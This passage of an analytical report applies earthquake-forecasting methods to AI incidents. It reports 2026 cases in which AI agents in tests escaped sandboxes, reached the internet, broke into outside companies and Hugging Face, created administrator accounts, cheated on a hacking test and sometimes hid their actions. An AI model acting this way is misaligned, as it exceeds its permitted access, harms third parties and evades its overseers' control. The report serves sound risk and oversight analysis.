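| OpenAI agent enters Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | 24 September | The prime minister announced it after a call with OpenAI's chief executive |
| OpenAI agents use US government websites in unexpected ways | Before 25 September | 25 September | OpenAI was reviewing its agents' internet use |

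The three Google cases, the Australian one and at least one of Anthropic's happened before OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July. At least one incident occurred in every month from April to July, but none was disclosed before 16 July. From then on, a new case came out every nine or ten days on average.

One disclosure did lead to others. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), OpenAI's announcement prompted the company to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic began the review on 23 July, had identified all three incidents by the next day, and on 27 July told Irregular, the outside security firm whose test environment it had been using. Irregular also ran tests for other developers. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reports that the firm notified all the relevant laboratories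 in late July and that the same security issues were behind the Google cases. Irregular also linked Meta's case to the problem Anthropic had disclosed, according to ABC News' *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026). OpenAI's announcement therefore led, through Anthropic's review and a shared supplier, to the discovery of incidents up to three months old.

Google's model broke into the three companies in May. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google found out about two months later, at the end of July. Google felt that it did not have to tell the public, and it had known for nearly two months when it confirmed the cases in September, only after *The Wall Street Journal* enquired. In August, a forecaster working inside Google would therefore have had a fuller record of incidents than one outside it.

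Similar behaviour was on record before July, so a series that starts on 21 July leaves out earlier incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes a METR report from May 2026 that documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some agents had escaped from test environments or tried to hide what they had done. In a letter to OpenAI, the US senator Blumenthal (2026) cites a *Time* article in which an OpenAI employee mentioned related incidents inside the company.

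Less serious incidents also seem to have become newsworthy over the summer. In the German case, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), researchers found about 17,000 posts on a dormant site that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. In the main US government case, agents read information that was already public, and OpenAI found no sign that they had compromised anything. Both cases were far less severe than the Hugging Face intrusion and might not have drawn much attention before July. Similarly, seismologists start recording smaller earthquakes when they improve their network of instruments.

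*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), an overview published on 30 November, takes its examples from the Hugging Face, Anthropic, Google and Australian cases, all of which happened by late July. Such incidents may have become rarer once laboratories changed how they ran tests. But the Australian case took 98 days to become public and the Google cases took at least 110, so the most recent months will at first seem to have had few incidents even if they had many, and an incident in October could easily still be unknown in early December.

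### Five reasons why incidents may come together

Incidents could cluster for several reasons. People may imitate an incident they have heard about, in which case the first incident makes others likelier. Capability may spread to more developers, which would raise the risk even if the first incident had never happened. If several laboratories share a flaw, or a model stays in use unchanged, further incidents mostly reveal a risk that already existed. People may also search harder, which uncovers more incidents without making them likelier.

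A forecast should still go up when an incident is evidence of a shared flaw. In an example with invented numbers, two laboratories use the same testing firm. Each laboratory has a 2% chance of an incident in any week if the firm's test environment has a serious flaw, and a 0.1% chance if it does not. Analysts think there is a 10% chance of a flaw, so they put each laboratory's weekly risk at 0.29%. If the first laboratory then has an incident, the probability of a flaw rises to 69% by Bayes' rule, and the estimate for the second laboratory rises to 1.4%, nearly five times what it was. The estimate rises because the analysts have learned more about the second laboratory's risk, not because anything there has changed. If the firm finds the flaw and fixes it, the estimate should drop to 0.1%, below the original 0.29%.

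Irregular's test environment had a flaw of this kind. Anthropic had told its models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. In one of Anthropic's cases and in Google's, the fictional company the model was supposed to attack had the same name as a real one. Irregular said in September that it had fixed all the known issues on its side weeks earlier. If so, most of the risk from that source is gone.

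A shared flaw does not explain every case. The Hugging Face incident began in OpenAI's test environment, where agents found a previously unknown weakness. The UK institute had allowed internet access on purpose.

Some of the same models were involved in these separate incidents. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the Hugging Face intrusion, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for one of the three cases that Anthropic found. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the UK institute documented 19 actions by these two models in July. In a statement on 4 August, OpenAI (2026) attributed incidents that two outside testers had identified to a combination of test settings and the models' growing abilities. A model with a tendency to overstep will keep it from one test to the next, so the first incident reveals the tendency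 without strengthening it. But if a model goes on training in conditions that reward such behaviour, as OpenAI's did between May and July, an early incident can make later ones more likely.

If the risk depends on which model is used, replacing the model should change it. Anthropic's oldest model in the three cases, Opus 4.7, kept attacking after it recognised that its target was real, while the newest stopped. Anthropic points out that these were isolated incidents, not a controlled comparison. Sabin reports that Google's model also stopped once it recognised that it had reached real companies.

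The incidents in the table show little sign of imitation. The agents were in training or taking tests, and according to the companies, nobody had set out to attack the organisations they entered. However, OpenAI expects criminals and other attackers to adopt groups of cooperating agents like the ones that entered Hugging Face, and it regards such deliberate attacks as a credible near-term threat. Hackers were already using AI by May, two months before the Hugging Face incident, as O'Brien (2026) reported in *Alphabet's Google disrupts AI hackers exploiting unknown digital flaw*. A rise in AI-run attacks after July would therefore not prove that people were copying that incident.

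Capability spreads over months as more developers build models that can break into systems or work unsupervised for long periods. O'Brien mentions that OpenAI had introduced a model similar to a rival's. The resulting increase in risk belongs in the base rate, not in the excess risk after a particular incident. The spread of capability may also have mattered less in 2026 than one would expect, because Anthropic's models used only basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and Google's model got in by guessing passwords or using exposed ones. These cases depended at least as much on an open internet connection as on unusual skill.

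Closer searching accounts for much of the pattern after 21 July, and it may keep raising the number of reports. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI is developing a framework for disclosing misaligned behaviour found in training, testing and use, and reporting laws in New York and Illinois take effect in 2027. Searching can also lower the real risk, because people tend to stop or fix the problems they find. Anthropic, for example, halted all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. A public incident can therefore make the next one less likely for a while.

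### Self-exciting models outside seismology

In a self-exciting process, each event temporarily raises the rate of further events. Models of this kind are also called Hawkes processes, after the statistician who introduced them in 1971. The ETAS model of earthquakes is one example. Researchers have fitted similar models to mass killings, terrorism and cyberattacks, where people can react to earlier events, but the evidence that one event triggers another is mixed.

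Towers, Gomez-Lievano and colleagues (2015), in *Contagion in Mass Killings and School Shootings*, studied incidents in the United States, including mass killings (those with at least four deaths) from 2006 to 2013. In their model, each mass killing with firearms led on average to at least 0.30 more, and the raised risk lasted 13 days on average. For school shootings the figure was 0.22, and the raised risk also lasted an average of 13 days.

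These effects are small compared with the hundredfold rises in risk that can follow an earthquake. Mass killings with firearms happened about once every two weeks, which gives a 39% chance of at least one in an ordinary week. In the model, a new incident raises the chance for the following week to about 46%. Each mass killing directly leads to an average of 0.30 others (the branching ratio), or about 0.43 including those it leads to indirectly, so most mass killings would have happened without an earlier one triggering them.

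Even this modest effect is disputed. *Mass Killings in the United States from 2006 to 2013* (Lankford and Tomek, 2018) examined the same period and did not find short-term contagion. Independent events also cluster by chance, and with a few hundred cases it is hard to tell a weak effect from none.

*Self-exciting hurdle models for terrorist activity* (Porter and White, 2012) modelled the daily number of terrorist attacks in Indonesia from 1994 to 2007. The modelled probability of an attack depended on how long ago earlier attacks had happened. Porter and White had to model whether a day had any attacks separately from how many it had, because most days had none and some had several coordinated ones. AI incidents may need similar treatment, since repeated runs of one flawed test can cause several incidents on the same day.

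A campaign of attacks can cluster because one attack leads to another, or because a political crisis makes all attacks more likely for a while. Mohler (2013), in *Modeling and estimation of multi-source clustering in crime and security data*, tried to separate the two with data on terrorism in Northern Ireland and Israel and on civilian casualties in Iraq. The model lets the base rate of attacks vary over time and attributes to contagion only the clustering that this variation does not explain. A model with a fixed base rate can wrongly attribute to contagion a cluster that a political crisis produced. The equivalent mistake for AI would be to conclude that incidents cause one another when a faulty test environment, or a sharp rise in the number of agents in use, produced the cluster.

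Studies of cyberattacks also have to deal with uncertain dates. Bessy-Roland, Boumezoued and Hillairet (2021), in *Multivariate Hawkes process for cyber insurance*, fitted a self-exciting model to data breaches in the United States and found that breaches tended to raise the rate of later ones, including breaches of other types and in other sectors. The model fitted better when this effect built up after a delay. But the public database they used lists when each breach became known, not when the intruders got in. Some of the apparent effect could come from companies checking their systems after hearing about a breach elsewhere, as Anthropic did in July 2026.

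The same model would give badly misleading results if someone fitted it to the disclosure dates in the table. Suppose one incident happens each month from January to July, but nobody notices any until a review finds all seven in the last week of July. The disclosure dates would show six months without incidents and then seven in a week, as if each incident had made another much likelier, even though the incidents happened at more even intervals than chance would produce.

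### Data that would show triggering

To test whether one incident triggered another, analysts would need to know when each began, was discovered and became public. These dates would also help separate the possible causes, because outsiders can imitate an incident only after it becomes public, whereas leftover files and lessons learned in training can have an effect from the day it happens. An increase in deliberate attacks after 21 July might reflect imitation of the Hugging Face intrusion, but an increase between 13 July and the first public announcement on 16 July could not. Even dates that seem simple need checking. CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* (2026) dates Meta's disclosure to a Wednesday, while ABC News dates it to the Thursday.

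People would also have to search every period equally hard. Anthropic's review is a useful model because it applied one search to a large set of past runs, so it had about the same chance of finding an incident from April as one from July. Other laboratories would have to report their results even if they found nothing. If every major laboratory searched the same months in the same way and published its number of agent runs with the dates of any incidents, analysts could allow for changes in exposure. They could assign the incidents to runs at random thousands of times and see how often chance produced gaps between incidents as short as the real ones.

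Analysts would have to decide in advance what counts as one incident. Anthropic's three incidents involved six runs, and in four of those an AI agent attacked the same company during the same exercise. Counting the runs separately would make one badly designed test look like evidence that one incident makes another likelier.

Each record should also name the model, the test environment and any outside firm involved. If incidents clustered only among laboratories that had used Irregular, the shared flaw would probably explain the cluster. A cluster among laboratories with no supplier, model or software in common would be better evidence that one incident had triggered another, although a general advance in capability could still produce the same pattern.

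It would take years to tell from counts and dates alone whether one AI incident makes another likelier. Suppose that each incident directly triggered an average of 0.3 others (a branching ratio of 0.3), about what Towers and colleagues found for mass killings, and that the effect faded within weeks. The number of incidents per two-month period would then have about twice the variance it would have if incidents were independent (1/(1 − 0.3)² = 2.04). Analysts would need roughly 25 such periods, or about four years, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In that time the base rate would almost certainly change, and a flaw that came and went could produce the same extra variation.

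Logs offer a quicker way to estimate the branching ratio. A laboratory's logs can show an agent picking up a password or file that an earlier agent left behind, whereas ETAS can only give a probability that one earthquake triggered another. With enough cases, analysts could estimate the ratio by counting how many later incidents each one led to. The published accounts of the 2026 incidents appear to contain links of this kind within OpenAI but none between laboratories.

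Effects that pass through training are harder to trace, because a model contains no record of where it learned a habit. The Decoder reports that METR has asked for independent investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. METR also suggests removing parts of the training data and observing how the model's behaviour changes. This would come close to a direct test of whether one incident makes another likelier. Investigators would train one version of a model with the transcripts of an earlier incident and another without them, then compare how often each oversteps in the same test.

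METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, though a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner. Most of the evidence will therefore come too late for a forecast covering the week after an incident.

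## How fast a raised estimate should fall

A forecaster who raises an estimate after an incident must decide how quickly to lower it, usually before anyone has established the cause. Seismologists can base this decision on a long record of aftershocks. According to Mizrahi and colleagues, nearly all the models behind the official forecasts in Italy, New Zealand and the United States centre on the Omori-Utsu law, under which the aftershock rate falls roughly as one over the time since the main earthquake. AI forecasters have no comparable record, so they have to work out how the raised risk should decline from its likely cause.

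### Four shapes of decline

Excess risk that falls in proportion to one over time drops quickly at first and then ever more slowly. It halves between week 1 and week 2, again by week 4, and again by week 8. This shape can arise when the excess comes from many sources that last for very different times. Suppose hundreds of companies run the same flawed software, and some fix it within hours while others take a year. The quick ones soon stop adding to the risk, so the remaining risk comes mostly from the slow ones and declines more slowly. If each source decays as e^(−λt) and the decay rates λ are spread evenly from zero upwards, the total is the integral of e^(−λt) over λ, which is 1/t.

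In an exponential decline, the excess risk falls by the same fraction every week. This happens when the cause is equally likely to end in any week, however long it has already lasted. The urge to imitate a widely reported incident might fade roughly like this. In Towers and colleagues' model of mass killings, the raised risk lasted 13 days on average, a half-life of about nine days if the decline was exponential.

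Some causes of excess risk do not fade over time. If a test environment has an open internet connection, the risk from that connection stays level until someone closes it, then disappears all at once.

Finally, the excess may never fall, either because the incident showed that the risk had been higher all along or because something has changed permanently. In both cases, the extra risk belongs in the base rate.

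In an invented example, a laboratory has a base rate of 1% a week, and an incident raises the risk to 5% in the first week, an excess of 4 percentage points. The table gives the excess in later weeks under each shape. The last column gives the chance of at least one further incident within 13 weeks, including the base rate. Without the first incident, that chance would be 12%.

| Shape | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 4 | Week 8 | Week 13 | At least one incident in 13 weeks |
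|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One over time | 4% | 2% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 23% |
| Exponential, one-week half-life | 4% | 2% | 0.5% | 0.03% | 0.001% | 19% |
| Step, with a repair verified at the end of week 4 | 4% | 4% | 4% | 0% | 0% | 26% |
| No fall | 4% | 4% | 4% | 4% | 4% | 49% |

The choice between the two smooth curves hardly matters. By week 13 one excess is about 300 times the other, but the total risk that week is 1.3% on one curve and 1.0% on the other. Over the whole 13 weeks, the risk differs by only four percentage points. Whether the excess is falling at all matters far more. If a forecaster uses either smooth curve while the flaw remains open, the real chance of another incident over the 13 weeks is at least twice the stated one.

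The excess also takes longer to become negligible under the one-over-time curve. With a one-week half-life, it falls below a tenth of the base rate in week 7. Under the one-over-time curve, it doesn't reach that level until week 40, so someone has to decide when to stop mentioning it.

### Which cause goes with which shape

Each of the reasons why AI incidents might cluster suggests a different shape. The matches below are inferences from how each cause works.

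| Why incidents cluster | Likely shape of the excess risk | What brings it down |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Smooth decline, starting when the incident becomes public | People lose interest |
| Shared flaw | Step at each laboratory | A verified repair |
| Same model still in use | Step | Withdrawing or successfully retraining the model |
| Spread of capability | No fall | Better safeguards, if anything |
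| Closer searching | No excess risk, although reports increase | Nothing needs to |

If twenty laboratories share a flaw and repair it at different times, each one's excess risk drops in a single step, and the industry's combined excess falls in twenty small steps that resemble a smooth curve. OpenAI's case is partly like this. On 6 July it told JFrog, which develops the server software, about one of the weaknesses its agents had exploited. OpenAI's own repair did not reduce the risk to other organisations that run the same software, which depends on when each of them installs a fix.

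An outsider who cannot see whether a laboratory has repaired a flaw is in a similar position. If the laboratory has a 50% chance of finishing the repair in a given week, the outsider's best estimate of the excess halves every week, as in the exponential row of the table. But the true excess is either 4% or zero. If the outsider learns in week 4 that the flaw is still open, the estimate should go from 0.5% back to 4%. The smooth curve reflects only the outsider's uncertainty, so any news about the repair should override it.

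Forecasters will often be unsure which cause is at work. They can then average the curves, weighting each by how likely they think its cause is. Suppose they give a 70% chance that the excess comes from imitation, with a one-week half-life, and a 30% chance that it comes from an unrepaired flaw. In week 8 the average excess is still about 1%, even after allowing for seven weeks without an incident. That is more than 30 times the figure for imitation alone, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of an unrepaired flaw.

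### Quiet weeks and tests of a repair

When incidents are rare, a week without one is very weak evidence that the danger has passed, yet such weeks are the usual argument for letting an estimate fall over time. Suppose the laboratory in the example announces a repair, and analysts put the chance that it worked at 60%. The excess is 4% a week if the repair failed and zero if it worked, so they estimate the excess at 1.6% a week. A week then passes without an incident. This would happen 95% of the time if the repair had failed and 99% if it had worked, so by Bayes' rule the chance that it failed drops only from 40% to 39%. It would take 24 quiet weeks to bring that chance down to 20%.

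Analysts can learn more from one good test of the repair than from a year of waiting. Suppose testers spend a few days trying to get round the repair, with a 90% chance of finding a hole if one remains. If they find nothing, the chance that the repair failed drops from 40% to about 6%, and the excess risk drops from 1.6% to 0.25%.

A quiet period is stronger evidence that a repair worked when any remaining flaw would be exposed quickly. In July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on its hacking tests. If agents had run at that volume for a full week after the repair and none had gotten out, that would have been fairly strong evidence that the repair was sound. It is therefore better to measure a quiet period by the number of runs since the repair than by the number of days.

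This matters most when a laboratory pauses its work. If the laboratory in the example stops every affected test for a month, the excess risk is close to zero then, but the flaw is as dangerous as before. A rule that lowers the estimate as time passes would count the pause as four weeks without an incident and start the fifth with a lower estimate. The estimate should return to its earlier level when the tests restart, unless someone has repaired the flaw.

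### OpenAI's July repair

OpenAI's repair in early July is the best-documented test of these ideas. The rebuilt server came online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July. About 12 hours later, according to the timeline in OpenAI's technical report, three attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed. The hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and at 00:06 on 8 July agents reached the internet through the rebuilt server. The repair had lasted 47 hours, with the hacking tests running again for at most about 24 of them.

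A forecaster who removed the whole excess on 6 July, because the company had blocked the known weaknesses, would have been wrong within two days. The three failed attempts gave little reason for confidence, because even if each had an independent 60% chance of success, all three would fail about one time in sixteen. They also happened before the hacking tests restarted, so they were weak evidence of what agents in those tests could do.

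The repair closed the routes in that staff had found but left the other causes in place. OpenAI's later analysis found that 198 of the 898 tasks in the test had never been solved by any model. These tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Training had made the agents very persistent, so those given a task they could not solve had strong reason to look for another route when the old one closed. Material that earlier agents had left behind was another remaining cause.

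A repair should lower the estimate only by the share of the risk it removes. Closing the known holes might justify a modest cut. Removing the impossible tasks, replacing the model and clearing out leftover files and passwords would each justify more. OpenAI has since measured one such effect with a test of how readily a model breaks into surrounding systems during the hacking exercise. In preliminary experiments, it found that this tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that customers get. That reduction would not apply to tests that deliberately leave those safeguards out, as the July ones did.

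The July case is better evidence against trusting an announced repair than against lowering the estimate on a fixed schedule. The agents got out again only about three days after the server failed, when a one-week half-life would still have left roughly three-quarters of the excess in place. Fixed schedules fail when a flaw lasts for months. In late July Anthropic found that its models had broken into outside organisations, as early as April, because a misconfigured test environment had given them internet access. If the company had known of the first break-in at the time and used a one-week half-life, it would have cut an excess of 4% to 0.03% by week 8, with the misconfiguration apparently still in place.

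The risk can also rise while a flaw stays open, and none of the four shapes accounts for this. OpenAI's agents went from first reaching the internet to breaking into Hugging Face in under seven weeks, partly by passing on what they had learned. If agents keep probing the same weakness, even an estimate that stays level may be too low.

### How long repairs and break-ins took

To draw a realistic repair curve, forecasters would need to know how long laboratories usually take to close a flaw and how quickly agents exploit one. OpenAI's timeline supplies a few figures:

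| What OpenAI had to stop | Began | Ended | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents reaching the internet through the original server | 26 May | 5–6 July | About 6 weeks |
| Agents holding administrator access to that server | 26 June | 5 July | 9 days |
| Agents reaching the internet through the rebuilt server | 8 July | 20 July | 12 days |
| Continued running of the model family involved, after OpenAI had identified the incident | 20 July | 29 July | 9 days |

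The last row shows that a repair can seem finished when it isn't. Staff reported on 23 July that they had shut down all work involving the family of models behind the intrusion. They later found another version still in use and shut it down on 29 July.

Most of the delay came before staff understood the problem. They then acted quickly, and in the first hours of 20 July they disabled 311 sections of the server that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. A forecaster should therefore ask when a laboratory recognised the problem, because a flaw that nobody has noticed has almost no chance of being fixed this week.

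Agents needed much less time than the people repairing the damage. They found a way through the rebuilt server within two days. Wijk and colleagues report that agents developed a general method of cheating on the hacking test within four hours. On 19 July, agents noticed a publicly known flaw in the operating system of the machine they were running on, fetched a published exploit and adapted it to that machine.

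These figures come from one company and mostly one server, so they cannot determine the shape of a curve for the industry. But they suggest that a one-week half-life is optimistic. It would have removed about 70% of the excess after 12 days and over 98% after six weeks, while agents still had the access in question.

OpenAI's approach to restarting work in August was closer to a repair-linked rule. Virtualization Review's *OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach, Adds New Safeguards* (2026) quotes the company as saying it was keeping its largest planned training run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones. Staff reviewed each piece of halted work before letting it resume, and some had to wait until it was moved to more secure systems. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that much of the research related to cybersecurity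 or to Astra, a forthcoming model, would stay paused until it met a tougher security standard. The incident was only part of the reason for these limits, as OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also cites early evidence that Astra might reach the highest level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework.

OpenAI did not attach probabilities to its conditions for restarting work. A forecaster could still use the conditions as milestones, lowering the estimated risk per run when a safeguard passes its test and raising the expected number of runs when a piece of work restarts. But if a repair halves the risk per run and the laboratory then doubles the number of runs, the weekly risk returns to its earlier level.

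### The Lake Elsman advisories

An estimate also needs an expiry date, so that people don't keep quoting it after the situation has changed. California's experience shows how easily people can misread that date. On 27 June 1988, an earthquake of about magnitude 5 struck near Lake Elsman, in the mountains south of San Francisco. According to USGS's *Quake Forecasting*, government seismologists estimated a 1 in 20 chance of a larger one within five days and told the state's emergency office, which warned the public. *A 30-year history of earthquake crisis communication in California* (Jones, 2015) describes this as the first public advisory of its kind, released 18 hours after the earthquake.

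No larger earthquake followed within the five days. In August 1989 a similar earthquake hit the same area, the state issued a similar advisory, and again no larger earthquake came within five days. On 17 October, 69 days after the second advisory, the magnitude 6.9 Loma Prieta earthquake killed 63 people and caused $6 billion of damage.

The five-day window came from the way seismologists had counted past earthquakes. The Los Angeles Times (1985) reported a study finding that 6% of southern Californian earthquakes since 1931 had been followed by larger ones within five days. The risk remains raised after the fifth day. Reasenberg and Jones's generic formula for California gives about a 4% chance of another earthquake at least as large as the first during the five days starting 18 hours after it, and about another 4% over the next 64 days. An advisory of this kind therefore expires with about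 half of the 69-day risk still to come.

It was still reasonable to end the advisories. The remaining 4% was spread over two months, so the average daily risk after the advisories expired was about a twelfth of what it had been before they expired. Precautions that make sense for five days, such as keeping extra fire crews on duty, may cost too much to keep up for ten weeks.

The extra risk of an earthquake as large as Loma Prieta had almost disappeared by October. The same formula gives the August earthquake's contribution on day 69 as roughly a 1 in 100,000 chance of a magnitude 6.9 or larger earthquake that day. USGS put the usual daily odds of a large earthquake in the San Francisco Bay region at 1 in 15,000. By this reckoning, the risk was close to normal on 17 October, the day Loma Prieta struck.

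The normal earthquake risk in that area was substantial. USGS's *The Loma Prieta Earthquake of October 17, 1989* includes a table of forecasts that a group of experts made the year before the earthquake. They gave the stretch of the San Andreas fault that later broke a 30% chance of a major earthquake between 1988 and 2018, although they assigned that figure the lowest reliability grade in the table. Anyone who took the end of the advisory to mean that the area was safe was wrong about the long-run risk, even if the added risk had passed.

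Seismologists disagree about whether the Lake Elsman earthquakes were related to Loma Prieta. In USGS's *The Loma Prieta, California, earthquake of October 17, 1989*, Olson and Hill argue that the timing may have been a coincidence, because two other earthquakes of about magnitude 5 had struck along the same zone in the previous 25 years. They also note that the Lake Elsman earthquakes were a full magnitude unit larger than any other earthquake within 15 kilometres in at least 74 years. In the introduction to the same volume, Johnston writes that most researchers had come to accept the Lake Elsman earthquakes as foreshocks in some sense. *Stress transfer by the 1988-1989 ... Lake Elsman foreshocks* (1999) calculated that they did not bring the spot where the Loma Prieta rupture began closer to breaking, though they reduced the clamping on the part of the fault that later slipped most.

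If the earthquakes were connected, the raised risk lasted much longer than five days, but if they were a coincidence, little was lost when the advisories expired. Officials in August 1989 could not have known which was true, and an AI regulator whose warning period ends without another incident will usually be just as unsure. It can truthfully say that the period has ended and give the risk for the next period.

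The warnings still did some good after they lapsed. Every department in the city of Oakland ran earthquake drills during the August advisory, and the city's emergency manager said the drills made a tremendous difference to its response to the October earthquake. This is only one official's account, and Roeloffs and Goltz point out in *California's Earthquake Advisory Plan* that nobody has studied whether the advisories improve public safety.

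California formalized the practice in 1990 with a written plan that includes instructions for ending an advisory. Roeloffs and Goltz count eight advisories since 1985, none of them followed by a larger earthquake within its window. They note that the 1992 Landers earthquake, like Loma Prieta, came after an advisory had expired. If each advisory had a 5% chance of being followed by a larger earthquake within its window, the probability of eight misses in a row would be 66%, so the record gives no reason to think the stated odds were wrong.

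In *California Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council Meeting Presentation History of Advisory Plan*, Goltz (2026) still considers advisories reasonable but calls the plan outdated. USGS now publishes its own forecasts, so an advisory can expire while a USGS forecast for the same area still shows a raised risk. The California Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council's *Public Meeting Notice* (2026) records that, at a November 2025 meeting, a council member from USGS pointed out that these probabilities would already be public and that the council would have to be consistent with them. An AI laboratory that ends its own warning while a regulator's estimate is still raised would cause the same confusion.

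### Renewing, lowering and closing an estimate

An expiry date on a raised estimate should mean that the forecaster will issue a new estimate by that date. If the old estimate lapses without a replacement, people will probably assume the risk has fallen. The new estimate may be the same as the old one, and it should be if the flaw behind the incident has not been repaired.

The rules proposed below follow from the arguments above. The figures come from the same invented example, with a base rate of 1% a week and an initial excess of 4%.

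| What has happened | What the forecaster does | Total weekly risk |
|---|---|---|
| The window ends and nobody has repaired the flaw | Renews the estimate with a new end date | 5% |
| The laboratory announces a repair, with a 60% chance that it worked | Lowers the estimate in proportion | 2.6% |
| Testers who would find nine out of ten remaining holes find none | Lowers it again | About 1.3% |
| A second, independent test of the same strength finds nothing | Closes the estimate | About 1.0% |
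| The laboratory pauses the affected work | Lowers the estimate for the pause only, and gives the figure that will apply on restarting | About 1%, then the earlier figure |
| Agents get round the repair, or another incident happens | Raises the estimate and starts again | 5% or more |

The forecaster should choose the closing threshold in advance, because there will be pressure to close early. A tenth of the base rate is a reasonable but arbitrary choice. In the example, the excess after the first test is 0.25%, a quarter of the base rate, so the estimate stays open. After the second test, the excess is 0.03%, which is below the threshold, so the estimate can close.

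The tests should use models at least as capable as those that caused the incident, under the conditions the laboratory plans to run them in. They should cover the original hole as well as the leftover files, any other copies of the model and any other service that agents could use to get out. OpenAI's first repair would probably have failed such a test, because the agents found another way out soon after the hacking tests restarted.

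Smooth curves are still useful when there is nothing to repair, as with imitation. The forecaster can then publish the whole schedule on the first day (5%, 3%, 2% and so on for a one-week half-life) and revise it only if something happens. If the excess risk has a mixture of causes, the forecaster can apply the schedule to the part that should fade and keep the rest in the estimate until there is a repair.

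Under a repair-linked rule, the estimate could stay raised forever if the laboratory never finishes the repair or never lets anyone check it. After some months, 5% no longer describes an unusual period, so the forecaster should stop calling the extra 4 percentage points an excess and move them into the base rate. Otherwise the laboratory could let the warning expire and appear to have returned to normal without fixing anything.

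A closing notice should give the current long-run risk, because many people will otherwise take the notice as an all-clear. A Californian news report, *Earthquake Advisory from last week expires today*, handled this well. It used the end of an advisory to raise the question of whether the state was ready for a major earthquake, which was still a risk.

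## Which evidence should change the base rate

After a large earthquake, the rate of further earthquakes jumps and then falls back towards its old level. If the base rate has risen, a forecaster who expects a return to the old level will understate the risk for as long as the increase lasts. The two cases look alike at first because both begin with more events than usual. Seismologists had to tell them apart in Oklahoma after 2009.

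### How wastewater changed Oklahoma's earthquake rate

From 1976 to 2007, Oklahoma had about one earthquake of magnitude 3 or more a year. In 2015 it had 903, according to state figures reported by Claims Journal (2019). Oil companies were pumping huge volumes of salty wastewater deep underground, where the extra pressure helped strained faults slip. Langenbruch, Weingarten and Zoback (2018) estimated in *Physics-based forecasting of man-made earthquake hazards in Oklahoma and Kansas* that the resulting earthquakes equaled more than 2,000 years of natural activity.

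Llenos and Michael (2013), in *Modeling Earthquake Rate Changes in Oklahoma and Arkansas*, tested whether ordinary clustering could explain the start of Oklahoma's rise in earthquakes. They fitted the ETAS model, in which every earthquake can trigger others, to the state's record from before 2009, which included 40 earthquakes in 34 years. With the same settings, the model forecast three earthquakes for 2009 to 2011. There were 100, and in their simulations the chance of 15 or more was below 0.1%.

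They then changed the model's settings to see which would reproduce the new record. The best fit raised the base rate from about 1 to about 15 independent earthquakes a year and also made each earthquake trigger more aftershocks. The total had reached about 34 earthquakes a year, so roughly half were aftershocks. An analyst who counted them all as independent would have overestimated the new base rate by about a factor of two.

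USGS's standard hazard map covers the next 50 years because that is the average lifetime of a building. In 2016 the agency added a one-year forecast, because the number of man-made earthquakes depends on commercial and policy decisions that can change quickly (USGS, 2016). The forecast gave some places up to a 12% chance of damage that year. USGS issued one-year forecasts again in 2017 and 2018, and all three relied mainly on the previous year's earthquakes.

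A short window suited the problem. *Likelihood testing of seismicity-based rate forecasts of induced earthquakes* found that the latest single year of data gave the best forecasts of where earthquakes would strike in Oklahoma and Kansas, and that older data did worse. But last year's rate is always out of date when the rate is moving. Llenos, Ellsworth and Michael (2015), in *Earthquake Rate Models for Evolving Induced Seismicity Hazard*, warned that rates in northern Oklahoma were changing too fast for this approach, and proposed updating the estimate whenever a statistical test detects a change. The table shows how far off a forecaster would have been by repeating last year's count for the whole state:

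| Year | Earthquakes of magnitude 3 or more | Forecast from last year's count | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 623 | 903 | 45% |
| 2017 | 302 | 623 | 106% |
| 2018 | 196 | 302 | 54% |

While the rate was climbing, the same rule would have given forecasts that were too low.

Earthquake counts fell because companies injected less. Regulators began ordering cuts in 2015, and market forces also reduced injection. By March 2018, according to Langenbruch and colleagues, injection was about 50% below its peak and the earthquake rate had dropped by about 80%. Earthquakes lagged several months behind injection because pressure takes time to reach the deep faults. Langenbruch and colleagues therefore based their forecast on the expected pressure from injection. They expected about 190 earthquakes in Oklahoma and southern Kansas in 2018, and Oklahoma alone recorded 196. The areas differ slightly,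 but the forecast was much closer than the 302 earthquakes expected if the 2017 count had simply repeated.

Regulators also made operators plug the bottoms of some wells with cement, so that the wastewater went into shallower rock. Skoumal, Barbour and colleagues (2024), in *Reduced injection rates and shallower depths mitigated induced seismicity in Oklahoma*, estimate that without this step the earthquake rate would be several times higher.

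Even so, the rate in 2018 was about 200 times the rate before 2008. The state's largest recorded earthquake, of magnitude 5.8, struck in September 2016, more than a year after injection began to fall. *High density oilfield wastewater disposal causes deeper, stronger, and more persistent earthquakes* (Pollyea, Chapman and colleagues, 2019) found that pressure below some wells could keep rising for ten years or more after large cuts in injection, and that the number of large earthquakes might fall more slowly than the number of small ones. By late 2025 the rate was far lower. The Oklahoma Geological Survey's *Oklahoma Seismicity Bulletin, September 2025* (2025) lists three earthquakes of magnitude 3 or more that month, and the December bulletin lists none.

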